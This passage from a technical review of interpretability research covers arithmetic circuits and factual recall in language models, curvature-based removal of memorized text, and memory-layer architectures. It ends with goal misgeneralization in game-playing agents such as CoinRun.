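where P is a probability before the replacement and P* is the same probability afterwards. If a replacement raises the probability of 38 from 1% to 3% and halves that of 158 from 80% to 40%, the two terms are 2 and 1, and the effect is 1.5.

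The choice of prompts determines what patching can detect. If both prompts are additions, a neuron that responds only to the plus sign has the same output in both, so patching it changes nothing.

GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, has about 459,000 neurons, and patching each one separately would take that many runs per pair of prompts. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

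`effect of neuron i ≈ (aᵢ(x) − aᵢ(x′)) × ∂M/∂aᵢ`

Here aᵢ(x) and aᵢ(x′) are the neuron's outputs on the two prompts, and M measures how strongly the model prefers one answer to the other. The estimate takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes every derivative. It assumes that the effect is proportional to the change in the neuron's output, so it can be wrong when the change is large. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) therefore used attribution patching only to pick 2,000 candidate neurons per layer, then patched those one by one.

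To check a candidate circuit, researchers replace everything outside it with average values and measure how much of the model's performance remains, which is called the circuit's faithfulness. A score of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than averaging every component. For Llama 3 8B, Nikankin and colleagues found a circuit with an average faithfulness of 0.96 across the four basic operations. In the middle and late layers, the circuit needed about 200 neurons per layer, or about 1.5% of each layer's neurons.

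### Four accounts of 36 + 59

Nikankin and colleagues argue that many heuristics together select the answer 95. One neuron might respond when the result is between 90 and 99 and raise the scores of those ten answers. Another might respond to multiples of 5, which leaves 90 and 95, and a third to odd results, which leaves 95. These neurons are hypothetical, but the researchers did find neurons that respond to ranges and remainders. Neurons that respond to just one of the two numbers in the problem often pass information to later neurons instead of promoting an answer directly. The researchers assigned 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of heuristic.

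They then switched off all the neurons for one type of heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where that heuristic applied, and by less on other problems. The model still solved many of the affected problems because it uses several heuristics for each one.

In Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published versions from different stages of training, heuristics already accounted for most of the arithmetic performance of the earliest version that was good at arithmetic. More of the final model's heuristics appeared gradually as training continued. The researchers found no sign that heuristics had replaced an earlier method, so the process does not resemble grokking.

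A neuron can respond to sums that are multiples of 5 only if the network has already combined the two numbers in a way that reveals the remainder. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose that this happens by rotation, as in the networks trained on modular addition. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. In their account, the models represent each number by its position along a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line combined with a circle gives a helix. To add two numbers, the model adds their angles on each circle:

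| Circle repeats every | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total angle | What it shows about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 numbers | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 numbers | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| 10 numbers | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 numbers | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 or 195 |

The position along the line can distinguish 95 from 195. On the largest circle, 94, 95 and 96 are spaced only 3.6° apart, so the smaller circles help separate them.

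To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched in a helix fitted to the model's internal state for a number instead of the state itself. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real state and 3.09 for a fitted polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect.

In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the two numbers' helices to the end of the prompt. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer. The researchers could not isolate the step in which the model multiplies sines and cosines, so they know the inputs and outputs of the central calculation but not how the model does it. The helix for the sum had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B, and the researchers accept that rotation may be only one of several methods.

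*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method, which avoids analyzing single neurons because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The researchers train a replacement for the model's neurons, made of units called features, few of which are active at once. They then trace how the active features influence one another on a particular prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and found two parallel paths for addition, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and one that determines its last digit.

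The second path contains features that act like entries in a table. One feature described in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* responds when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and promotes answers that end in 5. A small table can serve every addition problem, like the single-digit sums that people memorize. If the correct sum is 95, the nearest other numbers ending in 5 are 85 and 105, so the estimate of the sum's size only has to be within 5. In principle, combining the two paths gives the right answer without a separate step for carrying.

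*Modular Arithmetic* gives the account closest to addition as taught in school. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found largely separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits of the answer. For 36 + 59, the units group would produce 5 from 6 + 9, and the tens group would produce 8 from 3 + 5, or 9 with the carry.

Their main test copied one group's activity from one problem into another. The model normally gives 578 for 347 + 231 and 773 for 261 + 512. When the researchers copied the units group's activity from the second problem into the first, the model gave 573. In Llama 3 8B, such interventions produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of additions for the units digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates were lower in Llama 3 70B, at 15 to 34%.

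Those problems involved no carrying. In a further test, the researchers took the units group from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 carries a 1, and patched it into 347 + 231. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582, which includes the carry. The units group therefore does not seem to pass the carry to the tens group, but the test does not show which part of the model computes the carry.

These accounts mostly describe the same process at different levels. The helix describes how the model represents numbers, the heuristics describe what single neurons respond to, and the digit circuits group neurons by the part of the answer they affect. For example, a neuron whose input rises and falls every five numbers will look like a neuron for multiples of 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark modeled the inputs of 4,587 important neurons in GPT-J as combinations of such waves, which preserved about 75% of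 those neurons' contribution to performance. Baeumel and colleagues found a neuron for even results in the units group and one for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds group, although they inspected only a small sample.

Researchers still disagree about whether all this amounts to an algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark think it does, while Nikankin and colleagues contrast their "bag of heuristics" with an algorithm. On the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J was right 80.5% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. These results don't settle the question, because either an approximate version of a single method or many overlapping heuristics could produce them.

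The experiments mostly use numbers short enough for the model to read and write as single tokens, so they don't test addition on numbers of arbitrary length. Gemma 2 9B is an exception because it writes one digit at a time, and Baeumel and colleagues found that most of its relevant neurons were involved in producing the next digit. Changing one shared part of the model alters many different answers in a predictable way, which is evidence against a complete table of sums. But rotation on four circles works only over a limited range of numbers. The models also get worse at arithmetic when researchers edit their weights to remove memorized text.

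### The same sum in words

Someone who can add 36 and 59 can also add "thirty-six" and "fifty-nine". In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) found that language models are much less consistent. They tested 13 models from six families, with between 0.6 billion and 32 billion parameters and no alignment training. Each model received 2,000 problems in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words, with one solved example before each problem. The problems involved adding or subtracting two or three numbers of two or three digits.

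For each format, the researchers used attribution patching to find the 1% of neurons with the highest scores. They compared problems such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22, using the model's own answers even when they were wrong. Both prompts contain the same numbers, so a neuron that only represents the numbers scores close to zero. The researchers measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of neurons in both by the number in at least one.

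| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the digit circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | | |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

An overlap of 0.145 means that each circuit shares about a quarter of its neurons with the other. Two random sets of this size would have an overlap of about 0.005.

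The correlation of 0.75 comes from only 13 models, and better models might have both more overlap and higher accuracy for some unrelated reason. The researchers therefore also compared problems within each model. They measured how strongly each problem engaged the digit circuit by adding up the attribution scores of the circuit's neurons. Correctly solved problems usually engaged it more. In English, the correlation between engagement and correctness was significant for 12 of the 13 models, with a median of 0.38. The median was 0.32 for Spanish and 0.29 for Italian.

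The model almost always failed on problems that barely engaged the digit circuit. It did better on problems that engaged the circuit strongly, but still often failed. A plausible reason for these remaining failures is that the model also has to convert the words into numbers and the result back into words, and either step can go wrong.

Activation patching supported these estimates. The researchers ran each model on problems with plus and minus swapped, but set the digit circuit's activations to their values from the original problem. This restored more of the model's preference for its original answer on problems it had solved correctly than on problems it had gotten wrong. The relationship between restoration and correctness was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and was much weaker for random neurons.

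In Llama 3.1 8B, engagement predicted errors at least as well as classifiers trained to recognize correct answers from the model's internal states. In English, engagement explained 11.0% of the variation in correctness, while the model's uncertainty about its next token explained 11.9%. In Spanish, the figures were 5.3% and 20.4%. Uncertainty is therefore the better predictor of errors in Spanish, but engagement adds some information and links the errors to a particular part of the model.

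The digit circuit was useful for predicting success because the models usually answered digit problems correctly. When de Varda and colleagues built the circuit for Llama 3.1 8B only from digit problems it had answered wrongly, the circuit's engagement no longer predicted success on problems in English. When accuracy was equal across all four formats, a circuit built from any one of them predicted correctness in the other three.

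Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, used easier expressions, such as 2 × 1 + 3. Llama 3.1 8B solved 96.0% of them in digits and 85.2% in words, and the circuits for the two formats were relatively similar. The model used a different circuit to write the same expression out in words without calculating it. The circuit thus depends on the task as well as on how the prompt presents the numbers.

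A model can also use the same neurons for arithmetic written as symbols, word problems or Python code. Naganna and colleagues searched three Llama models for neurons that were important in all three formats, using only problems that the model had solved. In Llama 3 8B, the overlap was greatest among the 50 to 100 most important neurons per layer. For addition and subtraction, a shared circuit of roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer recovered nearly all the performance, as long as the attention heads and earlier layers still worked normally.

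The researchers then took problems that the model solved as code or word problems but got wrong in symbolic form. Copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one corrected over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85% of the multiplications. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that most of these failures come from how the model activates the same circuit, not from using a different one.

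The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. The copied activity comes from layers 16 and later, where many neurons directly promote an answer. By layer 19, a simple classifier can read the answer from the model's internal state more than half the time. The repair may therefore have supplied the answer instead of fixing the calculation. It does show that the shared neurons represent answers in a form that works across formats.

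On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons had exactly the same set of heuristic types in all three formats, although the sets usually overlapped substantially.

### Recalling a fact

The numbers 36 and 59 determine their sum, but nothing in the name LeBron James implies that he plays basketball, so a network can learn that he does only from text that states or suggests it. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind argues that this also limits what anyone can find inside the network.

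When a network adds two numbers, the intermediate results have meanings of their own. A particular last digit, for instance, has a short definition and helps with a tenth of all sums. Suppose instead that a network has learned a sport for each of 1,000 names, and that the names contain no clues about the sport. A neuron that responds to 300 of the names might help to find the answers, but no description of those names would be much shorter than a list of them. The exception is when they all play the same sport, such as basketball, but then the neuron already represents the answer. Only the name and the sport are therefore meaningful, and the steps between them are an arbitrary way of matching one to the other.

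The team reached this view after trying to reverse-engineer how Pythia 2.8B recalls the sports of about 1,500 athletes. The first layers combine the parts of the name, since neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" is enough to identify the player. Over the next few layers, neurons at the end of the name produce a representation of the sport that a simple classifier can decode. Later attention heads carry it to the position where the model answers. The team could not explain how the neurons in the middle stage find the right sport for each name, and suggested treating that stage as a lookup table without explaining its internal workings further.

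This failure is expected if the argument is right, but it would also have happened if the neurons followed a pattern that the team's tools could not detect. Real names contain some clues, such as an athlete's likely nationality, so recalling an athlete's sport is not always pure lookup.

Neurons can have the same basic form in arithmetic and factual recall. Nikankin and colleagues treat each neuron as a key, which determines the inputs that activate it, and a value, which determines the outputs it promotes. In earlier work on ordinary text, keys matched topics or short phrases. In arithmetic, they match numerical patterns, and the intermediate steps are meaningful because many problems share these patterns.

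Bilal Chughtai and others found that language models can also recall a fact through several independent mechanisms, each of which raises the score of the right answer (cited in Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026, *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*). If a model is asked which country a landmark is in, one mechanism might promote things associated with the landmark and another might promote the names of countries. Both would raise the score of the correct country.

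Answering a question that combines facts involves meaningful intermediate steps. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. They traced the answer and found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered Sacramento. They also found a shortcut that did not go through Texas.

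Looking up a city's state and then that state's capital uses a stored fact at each step, but the same two steps work for many cities and states. This also saves space. For 1,000 cities in 50 states, storing both the state and its capital for every city would take 2,000 entries, while storing each city's state and each state's capital only once takes 1,050.

### What a circuit does not reveal

A circuit can be faithful even if it contains two unrelated mechanisms. Rai and colleagues showed this in Llama 3.1 8B with addition and a task that requires remembering which object is in which box. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the box task. The box circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. The researchers then searched for a single circuit using a mix of both kinds of prompt. That circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, and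 nearly all of its connections were also in one or both of the separate circuits.

Even examples of the same task can rely on different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task variants across four tasks and three models. The variants in each pair belonged to the same task but differed in features such as wording or complexity. Each variant's circuit also worked for the other in only 43 pairs. In one arithmetic example, a circuit found on sums of three numbers also worked for sums of two, but a circuit found on sums of two did not work for sums of three.

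Anthropic's tracing method has a related weakness. Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model on each prompt so that its outputs match the original model's exactly, but they warn that it may still use different mechanisms. They therefore test their explanations by changing features and checking the effect on the original model. Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gives them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

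De Varda and colleagues likewise state that their circuits are sets of neurons, and that the overlap between two sets does not show what the neurons compute. Suppose one model stored every two-digit sum in a group of neurons, and another used a group of the same size to calculate sums. Disabling the group would destroy either model's arithmetic, and keeping only that group could preserve it.

Changing one part of a calculation can give stronger evidence. Baeumel and colleagues swapped the units digit and obtained 573, which was the answer to neither original problem. A model that could only look up complete sums would not be expected to combine the first two digits of one answer with the last digit of the other.

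## Removing stored content from the weights

If a network keeps stored answers and general procedures in different parts of its weights, researchers should be able to delete the stored answers and see which abilities remain. Doshi and colleagues did this in small networks trained on modular addition, where they knew what the algorithm looked like. Merullo and colleagues tried it in a language model, whose algorithms nobody knows in advance. They sorted the weights by loss curvature, which is how fast the error grows when the weights change slightly in a given direction.

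### Sorting weights by curvature

A direction here is a combination of small changes to many weights. Near a minimum of the error, moving the weights a distance ε in a direction of curvature h raises the error by about ½hε². A direction is sharp if h is large and flat if h is close to zero. The weights can move a long way in a flat direction without raising the error much.

Measuring the curvature of a matrix of 10 million weights exactly would take a table of 100 trillion numbers. Merullo and colleagues use an approximation called K-FAC, which James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced in 2015. It needs only two much smaller tables. The researchers run the model on about 20 million tokens of text. For each weight matrix W, they record the list of numbers a that enters it and the list g of gradients, which give the effect of each number leaving it on the error. They then average the products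 over all tokens:

`A = E[a aᵀ]`, `G = E[g gᵀ]`

The eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … of A are the patterns that make up the matrix's input, and their eigenvalues μ measure how strong each pattern usually is. The eigenvectors u₁, u₂, … of G are patterns in its output, and their eigenvalues λ measure how much each affects the error. Every pair of an output and an input pattern defines one direction in the weights, with an estimated curvature of λᵢμⱼ. The matrix is a weighted sum of these pairs:

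`W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢ vⱼᵀ`, where `Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀ W vⱼ`

The edit keeps pairs in descending order of curvature until they make up a chosen share of the total, and sets every other Cᵢⱼ to zero. Suppose the eigenvalues are 4 and 1 for G, and 3 and 1 for A. The four products are 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. The first pair alone makes up 60% of the curvature, so if that is the chosen share, the edit sets the other three coefficients to zero.

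In OLMo 2 7B, the researchers kept 60% of the curvature in two of the matrices around the neurons in layers 23 to 25 of 32. The calculation doesn't require a list of memorized passages, but the researchers used 500 known ones to choose which layers to edit and how much curvature to keep.

Memorized text is found in directions that are flat on average, although earlier research found that memorized examples are sharp. The earlier research measured the error on one example at a time. A small change to the right weights ruins an exact recitation, so the error on that passage rises steeply. But each passage depends on different directions, so averaging over many passages makes each direction look flat. If 1,000 memorized passages each have their own direction, with a curvature of 100 for that passage and zero for the rest, each direction has an average curvature of 0.1. A direction that all the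 passages use, with a curvature of only 1 for each, has an average curvature of 1.

The method therefore separates widely used directions from narrowly used ones. Even before any editing, the two groups respond differently to memorized and other text. At layer 22, the flattest half of the input patterns responded 23% more strongly to memorized passages than to other text, while the sharpest tenth responded 26% more strongly to other text.

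### What the edit removed

Merullo and colleagues gave the model 64 tokens of a passage it had memorized and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. The edit lowered the success rate from 99.9% to 3.4%. It also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between, rose from 19.0 to 22.8, which means the edit added about a quarter of a bit of loss per token.

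A rival method, BalancedSubnet, trains on a list of passages to forget and learns which weights to switch off. It did nearly as well as the curvature edit on passages from the same source, with the model still completing 6.0% of them. On famous quotations, which the researchers had not used to tune either method, the model still completed 60% after BalancedSubnet and 16.1% after the curvature edit.

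However, an edit that ignores curvature did about as well. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into components ordered by how strongly they transform an input. Deleting the weakest components, which requires no data, left 3.0% of the passages and 17.5% of the quotations, with a slightly lower perplexity of 22.5. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage in the 1-billion-parameter model, where it left 27.7% of the quotations, compared with 39.6% for SVD. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the strongest components may largely coincide with the sharpest directions, but they did not test this.

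The edit did not completely remove the passages. When Merullo and colleagues shifted the position of the prompts, the edited model recited 13.3 tokens on average, up from 6.6. They don't claim to have erased anything, and they expect that further training could bring memorized text back.

The content that survived is also consistent with the idea that the edit removes whatever the model rarely uses. The edited model wrongly placed Harry Potter's Privet Drive in London, but it still continued the opening of the United States Constitution word for word. Its accuracy on countries' largest cities hardly changed, while its accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78%. Both are stored facts, but the largest cities appear far more often in text.

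The effect on other abilities varied widely:

| Test | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |
| Computer science questions | 26.1% | 26.3% | 101% |
| Trivia, with the relevant article supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| Trivia from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
| Mathematics questions | 23.4% | 15.8% | 68% |
| Grade-school word problems | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
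| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 40% |

On the main tests in each group, the edited model's scores were 95 to 106% of the original's in logical reasoning, 74 to 86% in recalling facts and 66 to 74% in arithmetic-heavy mathematics. The improvement on Boolean expressions is weak evidence of better reasoning. It amounts to 12 more correct answers out of 250, and in the example Merullo and colleagues print, the edited model gets the right answer despite wrongly evaluating "False or not True" as true.

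They also edited the image classifier they had trained with 10% random labels. Before the edit, it gave the random label for 81.6% of the randomly labeled photographs and the true one for 10.5%. Afterwards, it gave the random label for 3.5% and the true one for 66.5%. Accuracy on new photographs rose by almost five percentage points, to 71.7%. The classifier had never trained on the true labels of the randomly labeled photographs, so it must have inferred them from features it had learned on others. The stored labels had been overriding a more general method, much as they did in Doshi and colleagues' networks.

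### Where the separation fails

In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in a smaller image classifier, a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. Fisher information measures how much a network's output probabilities change when its weights change. K-FAC approximates it, but this network was small enough that they could calculate it exactly for each layer.

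In one experiment, Bernstein and colleagues added 500 images of random noise with random labels to the training data. They then restricted one layer at a time to its sharpest directions. With about 45 directions left in the first layer, accuracy on real photographs was close to its maximum, while the network got fewer than 30% of the noise images right. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as they restored directions, so no cut-off removed one without the other. They conclude that the network had merged the two by that stage.

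This doesn't give a general rule about depth. Merullo and colleagues got their best results in the image model by editing the neurons of its first and last blocks, and in the language model they edited fairly late layers. The last layer in Bernstein and colleagues' network directly scores the ten classes, so it is not equivalent to a late block of neurons.

The result also depends on which data researchers use to measure curvature. In a second experiment, 10% of the photographs had wrong labels. When Bernstein and colleagues measured curvature only on the correctly labeled photographs, the sharp directions of a late layer favoured the true task, and the network recovered some of the true labels. When they included the mislabeled photographs, the separation became much weaker in that layer and broke down across the whole network. The calculation uses the network's own output probabilities,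 not the labels directly, but the mislabeled photographs still change the measured curvature because the network relies on its stored labels to classify them. This is a practical problem, since someone who already knew which examples were clean would have less need of the method.

Their mathematical model explains why a perfect cut may not exist. Each example has r informative features, which determine the true label, and d random "barcode" features, which only identify the example. Some training labels are wrong, so a linear model fitted to n examples uses the barcodes to account for the errors. Deleting the barcode weights afterwards lowers the average squared error on new examples by

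`V × d / (n − r − d − 1)`

where V is the variance of the label errors. With 1,000 examples, 10 informative features and 200 barcode features, the saving is about a quarter of V. But a real edit has to find the barcode directions from the data. If an informative feature varies too little, its direction blends into theirs, and the edit deletes part of the rule along with the noise. In this example, that happens when the feature's variance is less than about 1.45 times that of a barcode feature. With few wrong labels, it is then best to delete nothing.

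Bernstein and colleagues also trained a small transformer on prompts containing examples of a hidden linear rule, such as y = 2x₁ − x₂. The network had to work out the rule from the prompt and apply it to a new x. Training used a limited number of rules, so the network first learned to infer rules and later memorized the training ones. Keeping only the sharp directions in one layer of neurons made it better at new rules and worse at the memorized ones. This recovered about half the ability it had lost since its best point in training. The same edit anywhere else in the network made it worse at both.

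### What the loss of arithmetic means

One word problem asks for the total number of sheep in three cities. The edited OLMo model wrote out the same steps as the original model and calculated 4 × 20 and 2 × 80 correctly, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from the company where Merullo and colleagues work, concludes from such cases that most of the drop in mathematics scores comes from errors in calculation rather than reasoning.

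One explanation is that the model had stored sums, and the edit deleted them along with the memorized passages. Goodfire compares the model's arithmetic to the multiplication tables people memorize. But a general method for adding could also use directions with low curvature. Suppose one token in 10,000 of the text used to measure curvature is the answer to a sum. Averaging over the text then divides the curvature of a direction used only for sums by 10,000, whether it belongs to a table or an algorithm. Merullo and colleagues accept that the deleted directions could contain precise and sophisticated mechanisms.

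Circuit studies of other language models found neurons that each serve many different sums, so narrow machinery is the more likely explanation for much of the loss. Arithmetic may also suffer more from any disturbance, because a sum has only one right answer while an argument can usually be worded in several ways. Researchers could test these explanations by measuring curvature on arithmetic problems alone. A method shared by many sums should then show high curvature, while separately stored sums should still show low curvature.

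### Confining memorized text to chosen neurons

The curvature edit removes memorized content in bulk. *AI Engram* (2026) proposes a formula for removing chosen content:

`W⁺ = W Σ⁺ (Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)†`

Here Σ⁺ describes the layer's inputs on the content to forget, Σ⁻ describes them on the content to keep, and † is a form of matrix inverse. If an input pattern has a strength of 9 in Σ⁺ and 1 in Σ⁻, the formula assigns nine-tenths of the corresponding weight to the memory, and the edit subtracts that part. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) points out that the study reports no repeated edits to the same model and so does not show whether the method still works after several removals.

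Removal is harder when the memorized text resembles everything else the model has learned. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained small models on 20,000 children's stories plus another 100 repeated 128 times each. In a second version, the repeated stories had random tokens attached. They used two existing methods to find and switch off the neurons responsible for the repeated material. Removing the ordinary repeated stories damaged the model's general ability more than removing the random strings did. They argue that a model memorizes natural text partly by reusing its general knowledge of language. They also prove, for a simplified linear network, that ordinary training does not converge to a solution that separates memorized text from general knowledge.

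The obvious remedy of letting repeated text change only a reserved set of neurons, and other text only the remaining general neurons, failed in two ways. The general neurons learned less because they got nothing from the repeated text. They also adapted to the presence of the reserved neurons, so deleting the reserved ones made the model worse on new text, and the damage grew with further training.

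Ghosal and colleagues instead let every document train the general neurons, which made up 70% of the total. The other 30% were "sinks". Each document had an identification number that switched on the same 30% of the sinks every time that document appeared. Other documents used mostly different sinks, so they were less likely to overwrite what a sink had stored. In the general neurons, training on other documents kept erasing the details of any one document. After training, the researchers deleted all the sinks.

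Deleting the sinks from the small model raised its error on the repeated stories from almost zero to about two-thirds of the error of a model that had not memorized them. It predicted new stories about as well as a model trained in the ordinary way. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, the deletion closed at least half of the gap between the error on repeated stories and the error on new ones. These models still predicted new stories better than models that had seen each story only once. Because part of the gap remained, some of the memorized text must have been stored outside the sinks, and Ghosal and colleagues have not tested whether a determined attacker could extract it.

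The method also requires knowing which documents are copies of each other. It still worked when 10% of repetitions had inconsistent identification numbers, but much less well at 50%.

### Lookup tables built into the model

Other designs build a lookup table into the model from the start. In a memory layer, the model turns its current state into a query, compares it with a large set of trained keys, and retrieves the values attached to the closest few. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) made this practical by splitting each key into two halves. Two sets of 1,024 half-keys combine into about a million full keys, but the model compares its query with only the 2,048 half-keys.

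In *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024), Berges, Oğuz and colleagues added memory layers to Meta's language models. In a model with 373 million ordinary parameters, the score on trivia questions rose from 17.7 to 28.1, while accuracy on a test of physical common sense rose only from 67.5% to 71.2%. All the memory layers share one table, so adding more requires no extra storage but replaces more of the ordinary layers. Performance peaked at about three memory layers and fell when more were added, which suggests that lookup cannot replace the computation in the ordinary layers.

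*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepSeek's Engram, which uses the last two or three tokens to look up entries in a table. It is unrelated to the editing method of the same name. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about two quadrillion three-token phrases, far too many to give each its own row, so a fixed formula assigns many phrases to the same row. The model uses eight such formulas for each phrase length, which makes it unlikely that two phrases share every row. A gate then reduces the influence of entries that don't fit the context.

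Cheng and colleagues compared models of equal size and compute that divided their spare parameters differently between the table and experts like those in OLMoE. The best division gave 20 to 25% to the table. With roughly that share, a 27-billion-parameter model improved from 48.8% to 50.7% on trivia questions and from 50.9% to 55.9% on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. It is surprising that a lookup table helped more with reasoning than with trivia. Their explanation is that ordinary models use several early layers just to recognize a name such as "Diana, Princess of Wales". When the table handled this recognition, the model's fifth layer resembled about the twelfth layer of the model without a table.

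When Cheng and colleagues switched the table off after training, the model kept 29 to 44% of its scores on factual questions but 81 to 93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the supplied text. They conclude that the table is the main store of facts. But the later layers were trained with the table in place, so switching it off could also keep them from identifying a name whose facts they still store. Cheng and colleagues warn that this mismatch between training and testing adds noise to the results, so they focus on the two kinds of task affected most and least.

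Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple (2025) provide a better-controlled comparison in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*. They sorted 3.2 billion documents into topics and subtopics, and gave each of these its own block of parameters. A smaller "anchor" model processes every text, with the blocks for that text's topic added. About one time in 17 during training, a generic block of the same total size replaced the topic blocks, so the anchor was used to working without topic memories.

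In the version with 1.4 billion anchor parameters, replacing the topic blocks with the generic one lowered the average score on tests of specific knowledge from 54.9% to 51.3%. The average on tests that rely mostly on common knowledge and reading comprehension barely changed, from 64.5% to 64.4%. Topic memories made a much larger difference for rare facts. An ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter model gave the correct atomic number 17% of the time for the elements that appear least often in the training text, compared with 83% for the model with topic memories.

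Pouransari and colleagues also blocked the best-matching sixteenth of the memory bank in a smaller model. Its accuracy on atomic numbers fell from 70% to 20%, so those answers depended heavily on a known part of the parameters. But the anchor still stores common facts because it trains on every document. Removing the whole memory bank would therefore not leave a model that only reasons.

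## Goals of game-playing agents in new environments

Whether an agent has stored answers or learned a general procedure seems to predict how it will fail in unfamiliar situations. An agent with only stored answers should become incompetent, because it has none for situations it has never met. An agent that works out its actions from a goal should stay competent, so if training gave it the wrong goal, it will pursue that goal skilfully. Experiments with game-playing agents support parts of this inference, but an agent can also pursue a wrong goal skilfully without working out its actions from that goal.

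The agents in these experiments are trained by reinforcement learning, with a numerical reward for some outcome, such as reaching an object. Each agent learns a mapping from situations to actions, called its policy.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the two kinds of failure by comparing an explanation of an agent's path as an attempt to maximize some reward with an explanation of it as the result of following a fixed rule for each situation. They call the failure goal misgeneralization if the agent earns little of the intended reward and the first explanation makes its path more probable than the second does. They tried this on paths in a small grid. One path led reliably to the square where the goal used to be, and the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for a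 path from a policy that had memorized a single route and got stuck when it started from a different square.

In these extreme cases the inference holds. But the definition depends only on behaviour, so it can't show how the network produces that behaviour.

### A coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. A program generated many varied levels, so memorizing a few sequences of moves would not have worked. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

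Counting coins can hide this failure, because an agent that runs to the right will collect many coins by accident. Another paper on the game, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A simple program that moved right and sometimes jumped got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come entirely from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training largely fixed the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents pursued it much more often in the test. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere.

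The original agents' goal is hard to state exactly because the two parts of each agent had learned different substitutes for the coin. The actor chooses moves, and the critic estimates future reward during training. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. To separate "go to the wall" from "go right", the researchers made the end wall passable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor went through the wall all 114 times it got that far.

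Agents in other games also learned substitute goals. Agents trained in mazes with cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. An agent that had learned to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. In a game that rewards opening chests with keys, agents trained where keys were scarce later collected every key, even when there were twice as many keys as chests.

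CoinRun agents do not fit neatly into either half of the original inference. Their skill was general enough for new levels, but "go right" may be only a fixed tendency stored in the weights during training. A policy could combine that tendency with heuristics such as jumping before a gap, without representing a goal or comparing possible futures. Langosco and colleagues therefore say that their experiments do not show that the agents search internally.

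### How few bits a goal can take

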